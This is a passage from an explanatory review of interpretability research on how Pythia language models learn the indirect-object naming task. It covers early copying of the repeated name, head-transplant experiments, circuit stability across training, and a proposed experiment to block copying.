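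The last two columns of the table come from a test of whether the heads copy names. The researchers changed only what the selected heads read at the first mention, using a prompt with a different name there. The text and the second mention stayed the same. The original name's logit fell and the substituted name's rose by a similar amount, which shows that the heads were copying whichever name they read. If they simply raised the score of any repeated name, the change should have made little difference.

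The models seem to fail even though they can detect the repetition. *Detection Without Suppression*, which describes the same dip, reports that a linear probe detected the repetition with 99% accuracy in the smallest model while the model answered worse than chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe already reached about 89% before the model had any training.

### Moving a finished head into the early model

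In the finished models, some heads lower the score of the repeated name. To find the most important one, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average and looked for the largest fall in the logit difference. They then traced that head back through training. In the smallest model, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, but 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end.

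To test what this head had learned, they put its final weights into the same head at the low point and left the rest of the early model unchanged. The model then ran normally, so the transplanted head had to work with the early model's own activations. The share of the later improvement that this recovered is

recovery = (difference after transplant − difference at low point) / (final difference − difference at low point)

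| Logit difference | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Low point with the finished head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| End of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Recovery | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Recovery with eight random heads instead | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |
| Share of the improvement lost when the finished model's head is replaced | 59% | 46% | 42% |

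One head was enough to make all three models favour the correct name, but it had to learn a different computation to do so. Making the early head stronger was not enough. When the researchers multiplied its output by 16 in the smallest model, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%.

Such transplants don't always help. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), a model that fills in missing entries in a table of numbers goes through a phase of copying its input. Giving the model, during that phase, attention weights from after its sudden improvement did not significantly change its loss. In the name task, by contrast, the early network could already use the finished head.

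Several things could explain the part that the transplant did not recover. The finished model also has heads that raise the correct name. In the model with 410 million weights, adding the eight strongest to the transplant increased the recovery from 67.9% to 88.1%. Other heads also help suppress the repeated name, and a separate search found 14 in the smallest model. The transplanted head also had to use information from immature earlier layers. In the finished model, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68 when the researchers replaced the first feed-forward layer's output with its output from a prompt without a repeated name.

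Removing the head at the end of training undoes more of the improvement than transplanting it recovers in the smallest model, and less in the middle one. The two amounts would be equal if the head contributed a fixed share of the improvement, so the recovery does not measure such a share.

### A stable method with changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had studied the same task in the Pythia models and found much more stability. In their description of the finished method, some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this information to direct name-mover heads, which copy the correct name. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

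For each step, they divided the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, these shares were generally above 50% and changed little for the rest of training, although individual heads changed roles. In the smallest of these models, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model's method stayed the same.

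This doesn't contradict the reversal, because Tigges and colleagues took these measurements only after all the necessary kinds of head had appeared. They thought the circuits found at earlier checkpoints, when performance was poor, were generally not meaningful. The dip falls mostly within the period they left out. Their finding supports using the finished circuit to study later checkpoints, but not to explain how the circuit formed.

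The name-mover head that later lost its role is also among the 21 harmful copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin found in the same model. Four billion tokens correspond to roughly step 1,900, close to the low point. The head therefore seems to have copied the wrong name at first and later helped to copy the right one. This fits Dahiya and Blondin's finding that the 21 heads, as a group, eventually became useful in this model. Some copying heads may be a permanent part of the finished method, even though copying the repeated name is temporary.

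Other circuits also change after a model has learned the task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines how Pythia 1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model learns agreement early, but a head in layer 13 later replaces one in layer 15 as the main head carrying information about singular and plural, and the neurons connected to the main head also change their routes. Whether a circuit counts as stable depends on whether researchers compare the steps of the method or the components that carry them out.

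### Does suppression need copying first?

The experiments show that copying is harmful early in training and that strong suppression comes later, but not that copying must form before suppression can. The transplant doesn't test this either, because the transplanted head has already been through normal training.

Dahiya and Blondin offer two possible reasons for the order. Suppression may become useful only once the model can make the repeated name available, because lowering the score of "John" reduces the loss only if the model would otherwise give "John" too much probability. Alternatively, the order may come from the data. If copying a recent name is often right and sentences like the one about Mary and John are rarer, a model could learn the common rule before the exception without needing the rule to learn the exception.

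They trained several small models from scratch but did not block copying in any of them. In one experiment, they mixed sentences from the name task into ordinary text at different rates and tested the models on names that had not appeared in those sentences.

| Share of task sentences | Lowest accuracy after the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
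| 30% | no dip below chance observed | 75.7% |

The model with 30% task sentences learned the task without a visible dip, but the first test after the start of training may have come too late to catch a short one. A model could also copy harmfully without falling below 50%. The task sentences came from a pool of only 4,000, and the 30% model saw each one about 96 times on average, compared with 16 times at 5%. It had more opportunity to memorise the names, so its weaker result on new names is not evidence that the dip helps.

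Two other models, trained only on ordinary web text, showed harmful sensitivity to the repeated name at almost every checkpoint but never developed a strong preference for the correct one. Copying was therefore not enough to produce suppression within their training budgets.

No published experiment seems to have blocked this copying phase. Şahin and colleagues' method, HAPAX, would not block it directly, because it still rewards the model for predicting a repeated name when a different word comes before it.

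A decisive run would have to stop the model from copying the repeated name but still let it copy the correct one. Researchers could train the small model on text with 5% task sentences and, at each prediction in these sentences, cancel any positive contribution a component makes directly to the repeated name's logit. They would leave negative contributions in place so the model could still learn to suppress the repeated name. They would also have to apply the cancellation to repeated names in the ordinary text, or the model could learn to copy there. In a matched control run, they would cancel equally large contributions to unrelated words.

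Before comparing the results, the researchers would have to repeat the name-substitution test on all heads to check that no new heads had taken over the copying. They would then measure suppression and accuracy separately, with the cancellation switched off. A model without copying might never develop a suppressing head but still learn the task by raising the score of the correct name. In that case, copying would be necessary for suppression but not for the target capability. If suppression and accuracy both developed as early as in the control, copying would not be necessary for either, even though it normally develops first.

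The block would be easier to check in a simpler setting. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) reports that a one-layer, two-head transformer can solve a symbolic version of the task perfectly. With so few components, researchers could inspect every route by which the repeated name might reach the output.
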